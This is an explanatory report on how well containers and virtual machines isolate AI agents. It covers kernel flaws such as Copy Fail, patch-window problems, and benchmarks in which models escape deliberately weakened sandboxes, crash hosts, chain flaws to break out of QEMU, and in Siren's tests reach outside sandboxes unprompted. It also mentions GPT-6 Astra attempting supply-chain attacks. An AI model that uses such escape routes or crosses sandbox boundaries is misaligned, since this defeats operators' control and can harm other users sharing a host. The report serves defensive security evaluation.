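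According to Im, three changes to the kernel's cryptographic code, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, together created the flaw. Each was reasonable on its own, but the 2017 change was safe only if every encryption method wrote only to the memory meant for its output, and one method wrote slightly past the end. The kernel's developers fixed the flaw by removing the 2017 change, a performance optimisation that they judged to have brought no benefit.

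Im works with the security company Theori. One of its researchers suspected a weakness in this part of the kernel and gave a short hint to Xint Code, the company's AI-assisted tool, which found the flaw in about an hour. The public notice, Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, ranks agent sandboxes and other services that run users' code among the systems that needed the patch most urgently. It also advises blocking the vulnerable part of the kernel for untrusted code even after patching, as Docker's default filter now does.

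The table summarises which versions each flaw affected and when its fix appeared.

| Flaw | Affected versions | First fix |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty COW | Linux 2.x to 4.x, before 4.8.3 | 18 October 2016 |
| 2019 runc flaw | All versions of runc | 11 February 2019 |
| NVIDIA toolkit flaw | Toolkit up to 1.17.7 | Announced 15 July 2025 |
| 2025 runc flaws | Two in all versions of runc, one since 1.0.0-rc3 | 5 November 2025, in 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
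| Copy Fail | Linux 4.14 and later, before 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 | 1 April 2026 |

### The patch window

The patch window is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a particular machine. It is dangerous because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In 2019, runc's maintainers planned to publish their demonstration of the attack seven days after the patch, to give operators time to update. Sarai (2019) confirmed in a follow-up message that someone outside the group had posted a different demonstration within two days.

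A kernel fix usually protects a machine only after the kernel's developers write it, the makers of distributions (packaged versions of Linux, such as Ubuntu) adapt and test it, and operators install it. Operators usually have to restart the machine too, which interrupts every container on it.

Testing takes time because security fixes can introduce new bugs. An early version of the 2025 runc patches sometimes stopped containers from starting on busy machines. Sarai estimated the failure rate at around 3% in the worst case and fixed the bug before the public release.

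Developers can shorten the time users are exposed to a known flaw by giving distributions the fix privately. Sarai warned vendors about the 2025 runc flaws on 16 October, twenty days before the public announcement. Ubuntu's notice of its fixes is dated 4 November, so its users could update as soon as the details came out.

Copy Fail took a different course in 2026:

- **23 March:** The researchers reported the flaw to the Linux kernel security team.
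- **1 April:** Kernel developers added the fix to the main version of Linux, where anyone could read it.
- **22 April:** The flaw received its CVE number.
- **29 April:** The researchers published the flaw and a working exploit.
- **1 May:** The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were using, and gave federal civilian agencies until 15 May to patch it, according to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a notice on a small security site.

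On 29 April, many operators had no patch to install. James (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer, pointed out on the oss-security mailing list that the kernel's developers had not yet fixed any affected series older than 6.18. The researchers had tested their exploit on Ubuntu 24.04, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16, which all used kernels from these older series. Operators could disable the vulnerable code in the meantime, but James relayed a warning that the suggested method did not work on some common business versions of Linux, where that code was a permanent part of the kernel.

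The first reports of attacks came quickly. UCLA (2026) mentioned attacks in a notice to its staff and students on 30 April, though Borecraft wrote that Microsoft had so far seen only preliminary testing. A federal agency that patched on the deadline would have been exposed for 44 days after the fix appeared and 16 days after the exploit appeared.

### Why unlabelled fixes make the window longer

Distributions could have started work on Copy Fail on 1 April, but little about the fix suggested that it was urgent. In its description, the developers wrote only that they were reversing an earlier change because it added complexity without any benefit. The same text later became the flaw's CVE description. Kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman acknowledged this in a discussion of the disclosure, and said that the CVE team always copies the developers' text at first because it handles too many flaws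 to write its own (Greg KH, 2026).

The severity score did not help either. Solar Designer (2026), who helps run a private mailing list for distributions, counted 168 flaws that the kernel's CVE team scored on 25 April. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8. According to the explanation of Copy Fail's score, the flaw did not cross a "separate sandbox boundary", although it allowed escapes from containers.

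The kernel's developers had handled Dirty COW in much the same way ten years earlier. According to Corbet, Torvalds included the fix in a group of "cleanups" and mentioned it only at the end of the summary, as a repair to an "ancient bug". The updates for older kernels did not mention a vulnerability either, though the developers knew about it.

Some kernel developers defend this practice. They argue that every release fixes bugs whose security effects nobody has noticed, so users are safe only if they install every release. They also argue that labeling the known security fixes would draw attackers to those flaws and might lead users to skip the other fixes. Corbet agrees with much of this, but says skilled attackers don't need labels because they examine the code. He adds that many users cannot always run the newest kernel, so they need to know which fixes are urgent.

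Copy Fail supports Corbet's side. The kernel security team had known about the flaw since March, but a separate group of volunteers assigns and scores CVEs, and Greg KH says the two do not coordinate. Nobody had told the CVE team that an exploit was about to appear. The advice to install every update was also not enough for people on an older kernel series, who had no update to install on 29 April.

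Solar Designer asked the kernel's developers to warn distributions privately about the most serious flaws, about a week before publication. Greg KH (2026) replied that legal and government agencies allow the team to operate only if it gives nobody advance notice. The researchers could have warned the distributions themselves, but the kernel team discourages this, and Greg KH said openly that this was deliberate. The two sides had not settled the matter as of May 2026. Details of Dirty Frag, the next serious pair of kernel flaws, became public on 7 May. The researcher who found them had already submitted patches for both, but the kernel's developers had not yet fixed one of them, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*.

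An operator who runs untrusted code should therefore install every kernel update promptly, without waiting for a security notice. AI may make this more urgent, because a tool that can find an unknown flaw in about an hour could probably also help an attacker work out which flaw an unlabelled fix repairs.

### What counts of container flaws can and cannot show

Researchers have tried to measure container security by collecting and sorting known flaws. *A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025) covers exploits, attacks and defences. Other reviews categorise the problem differently, so their totals are hard to compare.

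*Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) describes a project that took 223 container-related exploits from a public database and sorted them by target (web application, server, library or kernel) and by result, such as leaked information or control of the kernel. The total is not a count of escapes, because an attack on a web application may never leave the container. The scheme also has no category for bad settings. The paper also describes a survey by Sultan and colleagues that sorts risks by direction: from the application, from other containers, from a container to the host, and from the host to a container. Only the container-to-host category covers escapes.

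In a more recent count, NanoVMs, a company that sells an alternative to containers, found sixteen escapes between the start of 2025 and early February 2026. Eight were in runtimes, and the company attributed the other eight to related software such as orchestrators, which manage containers across many machines. Readers might have concluded from this that the kernel was no longer a major source of escapes.

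The following months did not support that. Copy Fail became public in April, and UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*, a list for the university's staff, later added at least four more named kernel flaws or groups of flaws. In August, Privacy Guides' *18-Year-Old Linux Kernel Bug Allows Full System Takeover* (2026) reported another that allowed container escapes. Copy Fail had been exploitable since 2017, so machines already had it in 2025, but it was not in the count because nobody had reported it.

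The number of known flaws in a piece of software depends on how hard people have looked as well as on how weak the software is. Popular software such as runc attracts more researchers, and a new search tool can reveal many flaws at once in code that hasn't changed for years. Software with few known flaws may be well made, or it may have had little scrutiny. To estimate the chance of an escape, an operator would also need to know how many machines are still unpatched and how many have unsafe settings.

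## Can AI agents break out of containers?

AI agents can break out of containers that have a known weakness. In tests from the spring of 2026, one model escaped even when the weakness would take a security professional an hour or two to exploit. There is much less evidence about containers that are fully patched and carefully configured. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only six papers on whether agents can get past their boundaries, and some of these measure something else, such as whether a model will agree to run risky code.

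### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released the most direct test, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, each of which puts an agent in a container that the researchers have deliberately weakened.

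The container runs inside a virtual machine, which acts as the host. A file on the virtual machine contains a secret string, and the agent succeeds only if it submits that string. An agent that escapes from the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't reach the researchers' computers.

The agent has a command line and a network connection but no search tool, and in most tasks it is root inside the container. It is told that it works for a security company with permission to attack the system and that its goal is to reach the host, but not what the weakness is. In the first round, each model attempted each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

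| Layer | Tasks | Examples of the weakness | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | An account with too many rights in Kubernetes; flaws in Kubernetes and related software | Fewer rights; software updates |
| Runtime | 8 | Access to the Docker daemon; extra capabilities; runc flaws from 2019 and 2024 | Correct settings; a runc update |
| Kernel | 6 | Dirty COW and other published kernel flaws | A kernel update |

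Eight of the tasks depend on bad settings and ten on published flaws. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 (a professional could exploit the weakness in under ten minutes) to 5 (one to two hours). Two other experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed. All six tasks at levels 1 and 2 involve bad settings.

### The first results

The largest models solved most of the tasks at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, which includes Dirty COW and the 2019 runc flaw, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Many runs cost about one dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful escape used a weakness that was already public.

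In one level 3 task, the researchers gave the container the capability that Docker had removed in 2014 because it let a process open any file on the host. Claude Opus 4.5 tried several other routes before it recognised the capability and the published attack that used it. Its first version of the attack failed, but it fixed the mistake and read the secret file, using 47 tool calls in total.

Across all 18 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18%, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%. A section added to the paper later gives an overall figure of 56% for Opus 4.5, and the paper does not explain the difference. Technical errors interrupted 13 of Opus 4.5's 90 runs. Excluding these would raise 49% to about 57%, so they may account for most of the gap.

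Some low scores probably reflect unwillingness more than inability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5. GPT-5.2 stopped trying in 92% of its failed runs, and in nearly half of all its runs it wrote something that looked like a refusal, often asking for proof that it had permission. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, kept working until it ran out of tokens. Operators can't rely much on such refusals, because a newer version of the model, or the same model given a different prompt, might not refuse.

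The researchers also tried telling the agent which weakness to look for. Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5's hardly changed. Finding the weakness was therefore a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5. An agent could get the same kind of help from a published security notice.

### Ways out that the researchers had not planned

While building the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended escape routes. In two cases, a model logged in to the virtual machine. One guessed a default password, and the other used a login key that the maker of the virtual machine software had published for convenience. In the other two cases, the kernel contained an easier flaw than the one the task was meant to test.

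The researchers disabled password logins, replaced the key, and removed an unneeded kernel feature and a capability. None of these repairs involved the weakness the task was supposed to measure. Outside a test, an operator may similarly fix every known container flaw and still leave a default password on a service the container can reach over the network.

### The update: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about two weeks after AISI introduced the benchmark. The researchers tested it along with other new models and added the results to the paper. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five runs, including those at levels 4 and 5. It succeeded in 76 of its 90 runs (about 84%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 succeeded in roughly two-thirds of theirs.

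The new models had a limit of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit. The older models were not retested with the larger limit, so the rise from about 50% to 84% reflects both a better model and the larger limit.

In the first round, each tenfold increase in the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The newer models followed a similar pattern on the easy tasks until they reached 100%.

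This pattern is an average over many weaknesses, and individual tasks can differ from it. In the task with the leftover capability, all successful runs used a similar number of tokens. An agent apparently had to do a certain amount of work before it could succeed, so one long run was more useful than several short ones. In another task, some successful runs were short and others long, so repeating short runs might work just as well. A sandbox that contains an agent in a brief test may therefore fail when the agent has more time or more tries.

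### Agents that crashed their own sandbox

In the longer runs, agents sometimes broke the environment they were trying to escape. They typically ran an attack that damaged the container or the kernel, after which none of their commands worked. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs and in 47% to 65% of the failed runs by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

Marchand and colleagues count these runs as failures because, in real use, a crash would attract attention and end the agent's access. This is a reasonable way to measure escapes, since the agent did not obtain the secret, but an operator also has to worry about the damage a crash causes. In 18 of the 75 crashes, the virtual machine stopped responding. It stood in for the host, so a similar crash on a shared server would have stopped every other customer's containers.

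The crashes also make it harder to know what the models can do. Their success rates on the harder tasks levelled off as the token limit rose, but broken sandboxes caused much of this. A more careful agent might have continued to improve.

### What these scores do not measure

Every container in the benchmark had a weakness with a known exploit. The scores therefore measure how often an agent escapes from a badly configured or unpatched container, not how common such containers are. Several of the kernel flaws date from 2016 or 2017, and a well-maintained machine would no longer have them. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these attacks. The model that used the published login key, for example, recalled where to find it.

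Nobody was monitoring the agents either, so they could scan the network, try many attacks and crash programs without being detected. An operator watching for this might have stopped some agents early, but the benchmark does not test this.

Escapes were probably also less likely because the agents were simple, with no web search, memory of earlier runs or specialised tools. An attacker could provide all of these. The researchers recommend that developers treat a plain Docker container as insufficient unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Their results clearly support this for containers with extra privileges or missing patches. For a fully patched container with default settings, the recommendation is based on the continued appearance of new flaws, not on the test results.

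### Do containers hold when nobody has weakened them?

*SandboxBench*, from the Inspect Evals collection of tests built on AISI's software, includes a container with Docker's default settings and no planted weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape from it. The test required the agent to write a file to the host, which is harder than reading one.

The same model escaped from five of the seven containers that did have a planted weakness, as did GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model, took between 30 seconds and about a minute and a half for each escape. All three models failed in the other two containers. One lacked files that the agent needed to build its attack, and the other required a complicated technique. The prompts included hints, so these results are better evidence of how easy the bad settings are to exploit than of how well the models find them.

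This is encouraging but limited evidence for default settings. Inspect Evals reports a result on the default container only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models are far better at attacking software.

In July 2026, Red Hat, which sells Linux and container software, tested a container hardened with NVIDIA's OpenShell. The tool adds a system call filter, restrictions on files and strict rules on which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. In the first test, Red Hat tried to send the container's environment variables to an outside server, as an agent might do after a prompt injection. OpenShell blocked the transfer.

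In the second test, Red Hat used the Copy Fail flaw on an unpatched kernel, and a new container on the same machine received the altered file. The isolation failed at the shared kernel, and patching it would have prevented the attack. The same attack failed against a container inside a small virtual machine.

Both tests used prepared scripts instead of an AI agent, so they show what the barriers can stop, but not what an agent would find. Red Hat also sells the virtual machine product that did well. Docker's default system call filter now blocks the part of the kernel that the attack used, although Red Hat argues that a filter could not reasonably do this because other software needs that part. A container with Docker's current settings would therefore have had protection that Red Hat's hardened container lacked. The result shows that hardening can fail against a kernel flaw, but not that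 all hardening would have failed against this one.

### Can agents attack the kernel itself?

A container escape through the kernel requires an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to gain control. *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, tested the ability to write exploits in May 2026 with 898 real flaws, 193 of them in the Linux kernel. The academic authors designed the test, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provided feedback, model access and help with some experiments.

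An agent receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to build a working exploit within two hours. In the kernel tasks, the agent's program runs in a restricted environment made from namespaces and reduced capabilities, inside a virtual machine. To succeed, the agent has to gain control of the kernel and escape that environment.

The researchers first tested the models with two common protections switched off. One places the kernel at a random position in memory, so an attacker cannot predict where its code and data are. The other stops ordinary programs from creating user namespaces. The researchers then turned both on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

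| Model | Kernel tasks solved, protections off | Still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 of 193 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 of 193 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 193 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 193 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 solved no kernel tasks. The protections stopped about two-thirds of the otherwise successful attacks. This supports the earlier advice to restrict user namespaces, although an attacker needs only one attack that still works.

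The scores are much lower than on SandboxEscapeBench because most of these tasks have no complete published solution, so the agent has to work one out. They may still underestimate what the models can do, because each model had one attempt at each task and an exploit counted only if it used the flaw in the task. Across all 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 gained control another 90 times through a different flaw, and Mythos Preview did so 69 times. In a separate experiment on the whole benchmark, Mythos Preview had 127 working exploits after two hours and 204 after six, and was still improving.

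For these tests, the companies had turned off the filters that normally block requests for attack code. With OpenAI's standard filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The provider's filters therefore give operators of commercial models some protection beyond the container itself.

### Results for models released since September 2026

Mythos Preview solved all of SandboxEscapeBench's public tasks, so they can no longer show how much newer models have improved. Other tests suggest that models have continued to get better at attacking software. Gooding (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, and found zero-days on its own.

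On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

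Zero Energy is a network, so these results don't measure how often agents escape containers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that there were no defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the results weaken the argument that agents succeed only when testers plant a flaw for them to find. A real incident also weakens it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment through a zero-day vulnerability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* summarises the incident.

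### Do agents try to get out when nobody asks them to?

SandboxEscapeBench instructs the agent to escape, but Siren, a test Anthropic published on 24 November 2026, does not. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the agent gets a routine job in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that something outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help it finish.

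According to a news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Siren uses 26 weakened sandboxes, including Docker containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. It reports that Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside the sandbox or tried to in 21–32% of scenarios. They then used what they found without a reasonable justification in 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

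These rates come from situations designed to tempt the agent, so they do not predict how often agents would cross a boundary in ordinary work. Anthropic is also testing its own models. But the results show that newer models still often cross a weak boundary without an attacker or an instruction to escape, even if they now do less harm afterwards.

Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked access. Anthropic warns that such instructions do not replace repairing the sandbox. They would also do little against prompt injection.

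### What happens over thousands of runs?

Even a very small chance of escape can matter if an organisation runs agents often enough. Suppose the chance of an escape is 1 in 10,000 per run. This number is only an example, as nobody has measured the real one. The chance that a single run passes without an escape is 0.9999. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the others, the chance that 10,000 runs all pass without an escape is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one escape is the remainder:

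1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

With 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape would be about 10%, and with 30,000 it would be about 95%. Keeping that chance to 1% over 10,000 runs would require a sandbox that fails only about once in a million runs.

A short test can't rule out a small chance of escape. In the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, each model had about 25 runs at levels 4 and 5, and all of them failed. A model with an 11% chance of success on each run would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 25. Researchers would need tens of thousands of runs to detect a risk as small as 1 in 10,000.

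Real runs are not independent, mainly because they share the same software. An organisation usually starts all its containers from the same settings, on machines with the same kernel, so any flaw that the agent can exploit is present in every run.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an organisation's containers have such a flaw and that, if they do, an agent escapes in one of every 100 runs. The average chance per run is still 1 in 10,000. But the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is only about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the flaw doesn't exist. If it does exist, the organisation can expect about 100 escapes. Treating the runs as independent would exaggerate the chance of a first escape and understate the chance of many.

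Runs of the same model can also be connected, because copies of a model tend to have the same strengths and gaps. Another run of that model may therefore add less than a run of a different one. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. An attacker can also connect runs by hiding a prompt injection in a popular package that thousands of agents download in the same week.

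The chance of escape also changes over time. When the Copy Fail exploit became public, escape became easier on every unpatched machine at once. A new model can also make escape more likely, as Mythos Preview did on the hardest tasks. Ten thousand runs without an escape are therefore weak evidence about the next run if the organisation has just switched to a stronger model or someone has just published a flaw in the kernel it uses.

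## Do virtual machines hold better than containers?

Virtual machines protect the host from flaws in the Linux kernel better than containers do, because code inside a VM runs on its own kernel and can't attack the host's directly. But they don't reliably contain an AI agent that is good at finding software flaws. In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a test in which such an agent broke out of a standard VM, even after the researcher had updated the VM's software. The agent failed to escape Firecracker, a smaller kind of VM, but by October a security researcher had found a way out of a Firecracker sandbox.

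### How a virtual machine separates code

Programs in a VM make system calls as usual, but the VM's own kernel, called the guest kernel, handles them. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the VM. To affect the host, the attacker must also exploit a weakness in one of the parts that connect the VM to the host.

The processor keeps the memory of different virtual machines (VMs) apart. Every program uses addresses that the processor translates into physical locations, using tables that the kernel maintains. In a VM, the processor translates twice. The guest kernel's tables turn a program's address into a location in the VM's simulated memory, and a second set of tables, which only the hypervisor can change, turns that into a location in the real machine. The guest can write anything in its own tables, but no address leads to memory that the hypervisor has not assigned to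 it. Edera, a company that sells VM-based isolation, also uses a hardware unit called the IOMMU, which applies similar limits to devices that access memory directly.

Some instructions, such as those that change the processor's settings, would be dangerous for a guest to run directly. When a guest tries to run one, the processor pauses the guest and switches to the hypervisor, which handles the instruction. On Linux the usual hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the kernel.

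A VM also needs devices such as a disk and a network card. An ordinary program on the host simulates them by reading the guest's requests and carrying them out.

The test that read a settings file in a container would therefore take a longer route in a VM. The guest kernel would check the permissions, find the file and request the data from the simulated disk. The processor would pause the guest, and the device program would call the host's kernel to read part of the file that stores the VM's whole disk. The host's kernel still handles part of the request, so an attacker may be able to reach a flaw in it or use up the host's resources. But the code in the VM can't choose which system call the device program makes or which host file it opens.

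### QEMU, Firecracker and gVisor

QEMU is a program that can simulate almost any computer, including old hardware that few people still use. Combined with KVM, it provides a full virtual machine. Amazon developed Firecracker, a much smaller replacement for QEMU that simulates only a few simple devices, such as a disk and a network card. Its virtual machines, called microVMs, are designed to start fast and expose little to attackers.

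gVisor, the system that OpenAI chose for its 2021 tests, does not simulate a computer. Its substitute kernel runs as an ordinary program on the host and answers most system calls itself. It needs some help from the host's kernel, but a seccomp filter limits it to a few dozen kinds of call. An attacker who takes over the substitute kernel is still inside a restricted process, and needs a second flaw that those few calls can reach.

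| Design | What answers the code's system calls | What the code can attack to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, through every call the filter allows |
| QEMU with KVM | A guest kernel | KVM and a large set of simulated devices |
| Firecracker with KVM | A guest kernel | KVM and a few simulated devices |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel | The substitute kernel, then the host's kernel through a few kinds of call |

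The designs differ greatly in size. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020), written by Amazon engineers about their own system, puts QEMU at more than 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker at about 50,000. Both also rely on KVM, which added 120,000 lines. A news item in Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* puts Linux 7.4 at nearly 42 million lines, although much of the kernel is drivers for hardware that a given machine doesn't have.

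A Firecracker microVM starts in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, according to Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents. One host can create 150 of them per second, and programs run 2–8% slower than directly on the hardware. The memory figure excludes what the guest itself uses, which is usually far more. Agache and colleagues measured about 131 MB of added memory for QEMU. A full VM also tends to start more slowly, because it has more devices to set up and often a whole operating system to load. gVisor has no guest kernel to start, but it slows programs that make many system calls.

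Marchand and colleagues point out that large cloud providers typically use microVMs or substitute kernels for AI-run code, while many open-source agents and tools on developers' own computers use standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility. Wu and Gu (2026) explain that giving each container its own kernel slows it down more when the provider's machines are themselves VMs, because every switch between guest and hypervisor takes longer. Agents also need memory in sudden bursts, which a VM handles less flexibly than a container.

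A VM can also hide the agent's activity from the people monitoring it. Companies that tried Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their security monitoring software could not detect what the agent was doing inside the VM. The software ran on the host, where the VM appeared as a single process. Anthropic now lets administrators collect logs afterwards but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

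### Dirty Frag in a container and in a microVM

The Dirty Frag flaws of May 2026 allowed a direct comparison of virtual machines and containers. Microsoft (2026) describes them as errors in the kernel's networking and memory-fragment code that let an ordinary user become root, more reliably than exploits that depend on precise timing. Like Copy Fail, they let a program change files in the shared page cache.

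Declaw, which sells Firecracker sandboxes for AI agents, ran the public exploit in a Docker container and in a microVM. In the container, an ordinary user became root in under two seconds. Docker's seccomp filter was on, but it allowed the system calls the exploit needed.

In the microVM, the code started as root, with every capability and no seccomp filter, on an unpatched guest kernel. The exploit worked there too, but it affected only the guest kernel and its cached files. Declaw then tried and failed to reach the host. It could not see the host's kernel or processes, and all of the host's network ports were closed.

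Declaw has an interest in this result, and its account of the container test is less conclusive than it sounds. After becoming root, the testers read a protected password file, the kernel's start-up settings and the location of Docker's files. Ordinary containers often expose the last two, and Declaw does not specify whether the password file belonged to the host or the container. Red Hat's test of Copy Fail is clearer evidence that a flaw of this kind reaches beyond one container.

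The VM contained the damage in both companies' tests, but neither test involved a flaw in the VM software itself.

### How Claude Cowork got out of its virtual machine

Claude Cowork's VM failed to contain an attack using a similar kernel flaw because it shared too much with the host. Researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed the escape on 23 July 2026 and called it SharedRoot. They connected one folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent a short message. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, the agent then read and wrote files far outside that folder without asking for permission. It could reach everything the logged-in user could, including login keys and cloud passwords.

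The escape depended on two weaknesses. A flaw in the guest kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let the agent become root inside the VM. The VM also had access to the Mac's files through a shared folder meant only for root in the guest. The agent did not have to break the hypervisor, because the guest kernel enforced the restriction on the shared folder.

This does not match Anthropic's description from May. Anthropic wrote that the VM could access the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". It also said that Cowork enforced two of its six main isolation mechanisms outside the guest kernel, so that they would keep working if an agent became root. In the version Accomplish AI tested, the limit on folders evidently failed.

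Linux's developers had patched the kernel flaw in mid-June, according to Techzine, so an up-to-date guest kernel would have blocked this attack. But another flaw of the same kind would make the attack possible again. A more lasting fix is for the host to share only the folder the user selects, so that an attacker with root access in the guest can't reach the host's other files.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and released no specific fix. Later versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, which avoids this route to the Mac. People who run it locally remain exposed unless they change their settings, for example by restricting the shared files and preventing ordinary users in the guest from creating user namespaces. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

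Running the VM in the cloud also has limits. In its safety advice for Cowork, Anthropic explains that isolation restricts where the agent's code runs, but not what the agent reads or does. A cloud session can still change files in folders the user has connected, and when it opens local files, it processes them on Anthropic's servers.

### The Trail of Bits test

An agent can also attack the virtual machine software itself. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits, which had early access to OpenAI's security model GPT-5.6-Cyber, gave the model this task. Dinaburg's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an ordinary QEMU and KVM virtual machine on a personal development computer running Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates.

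The agent was told that it was in a hacking contest and had to read a particular file on the host. The agent ran on the host but could log in to the VM and do anything there. Dinaburg gave it little guidance, and mostly restarted the computer when the agent's experiments crashed it.

| Round | What Dinaburg had updated | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing specially for the test | A KVM flaw made public a few weeks earlier | The host crashed |
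| 2 | The host's kernel, to Debian's latest version | Two flaws in libslirp, a networking library for VMs | Escape |
| 3 | QEMU and libslirp, rebuilt from the newest source code with few features | Three zero-days and one KVM flaw that Debian had not yet fixed | Escape |

Dinaburg counts all three rounds as escapes. The first is doubtful, because the attack froze the host before the agent could read the file, though Dinaburg was confident that the agent would have succeeded with more work. SandboxEscapeBench counts crashes as failures, and by that stricter standard the agent escaped twice.

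The KVM flaw in the first round is Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), found by Hyunwoo Kim, who also disclosed Dirty Frag. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) reports that it was 16 years old. It mainly threatens hosts that let guests run their own virtual machines. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). No complete public exploit existed, so the agent wrote its own in about an hour. Updating the kernel removed the flaw.

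In the second round, the agent exploited the patch window. It identified the version of libslirp and combined two flaws in it. One had a CVE number, and the other had been fixed without anyone labelling it a security problem. Debian 12 still shipped the old version, and Dinaburg had not known the library was there.

In the third round, the agent worked for about 12 hours. It first tried the host's printing service, but AppArmor stopped it. It then tried flaws in the processor, which proved too unreliable. Finally, it examined the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries, and combined four flaws into a reliable escape.

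| Software | Kind of flaw | Patch status when Trail of Bits published |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU | Missing check on overlapping areas of memory | Reported, not yet fixed |
| KVM | Memory-translation table left out of date | Fixed in the newest source code; details withheld until older versions had the fix |
| KVM | Outdated information reused in memory translation | Fixed in the newest source code but not in Debian's kernel |
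| libslirp | Copying more data than a network packet contained | Reported, not yet fixed |

The agent also found four flaws that it did not use. Hardening had blocked two of them. AppArmor kept the printing service from accessing the files the agent needed, and the agent could not reach a flaw in QEMU's display code because the VM had no display. Of the other two, one was less reliable than the agent's main attack, and the other had been shown only to crash QEMU and corrupt a limited amount of its data.

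Dinaburg concludes that an off-the-shelf VM can no longer contain a capable agent, and recommends distributions that deliver updates quickly. In the third round, however, fast updates would have removed only one of the four flaws beforehand, because the other three were not yet known. Other advice is to limit how long an agent can work, give it a clean environment each time, and watch what it does.

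### How far the result applies

This was one researcher's test on one computer, with no repeated trials, so it can't show how often the agent would succeed. The computer was also easier to attack than a well-run server, because its Linux version received some fixes late and Dinaburg had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws to make the computer faster.

Running on the host may also have helped the agent, because it could learn the exact versions of the host's software and keep working when the VM crashed. An agent confined to the VM would have to infer more about its surroundings and would lose its work in a crash, so it would probably have needed longer to find and use the flaws. The flaws were real wherever the agent ran, and Dinaburg accepted running it on the host because the final attack could be checked for cheating.

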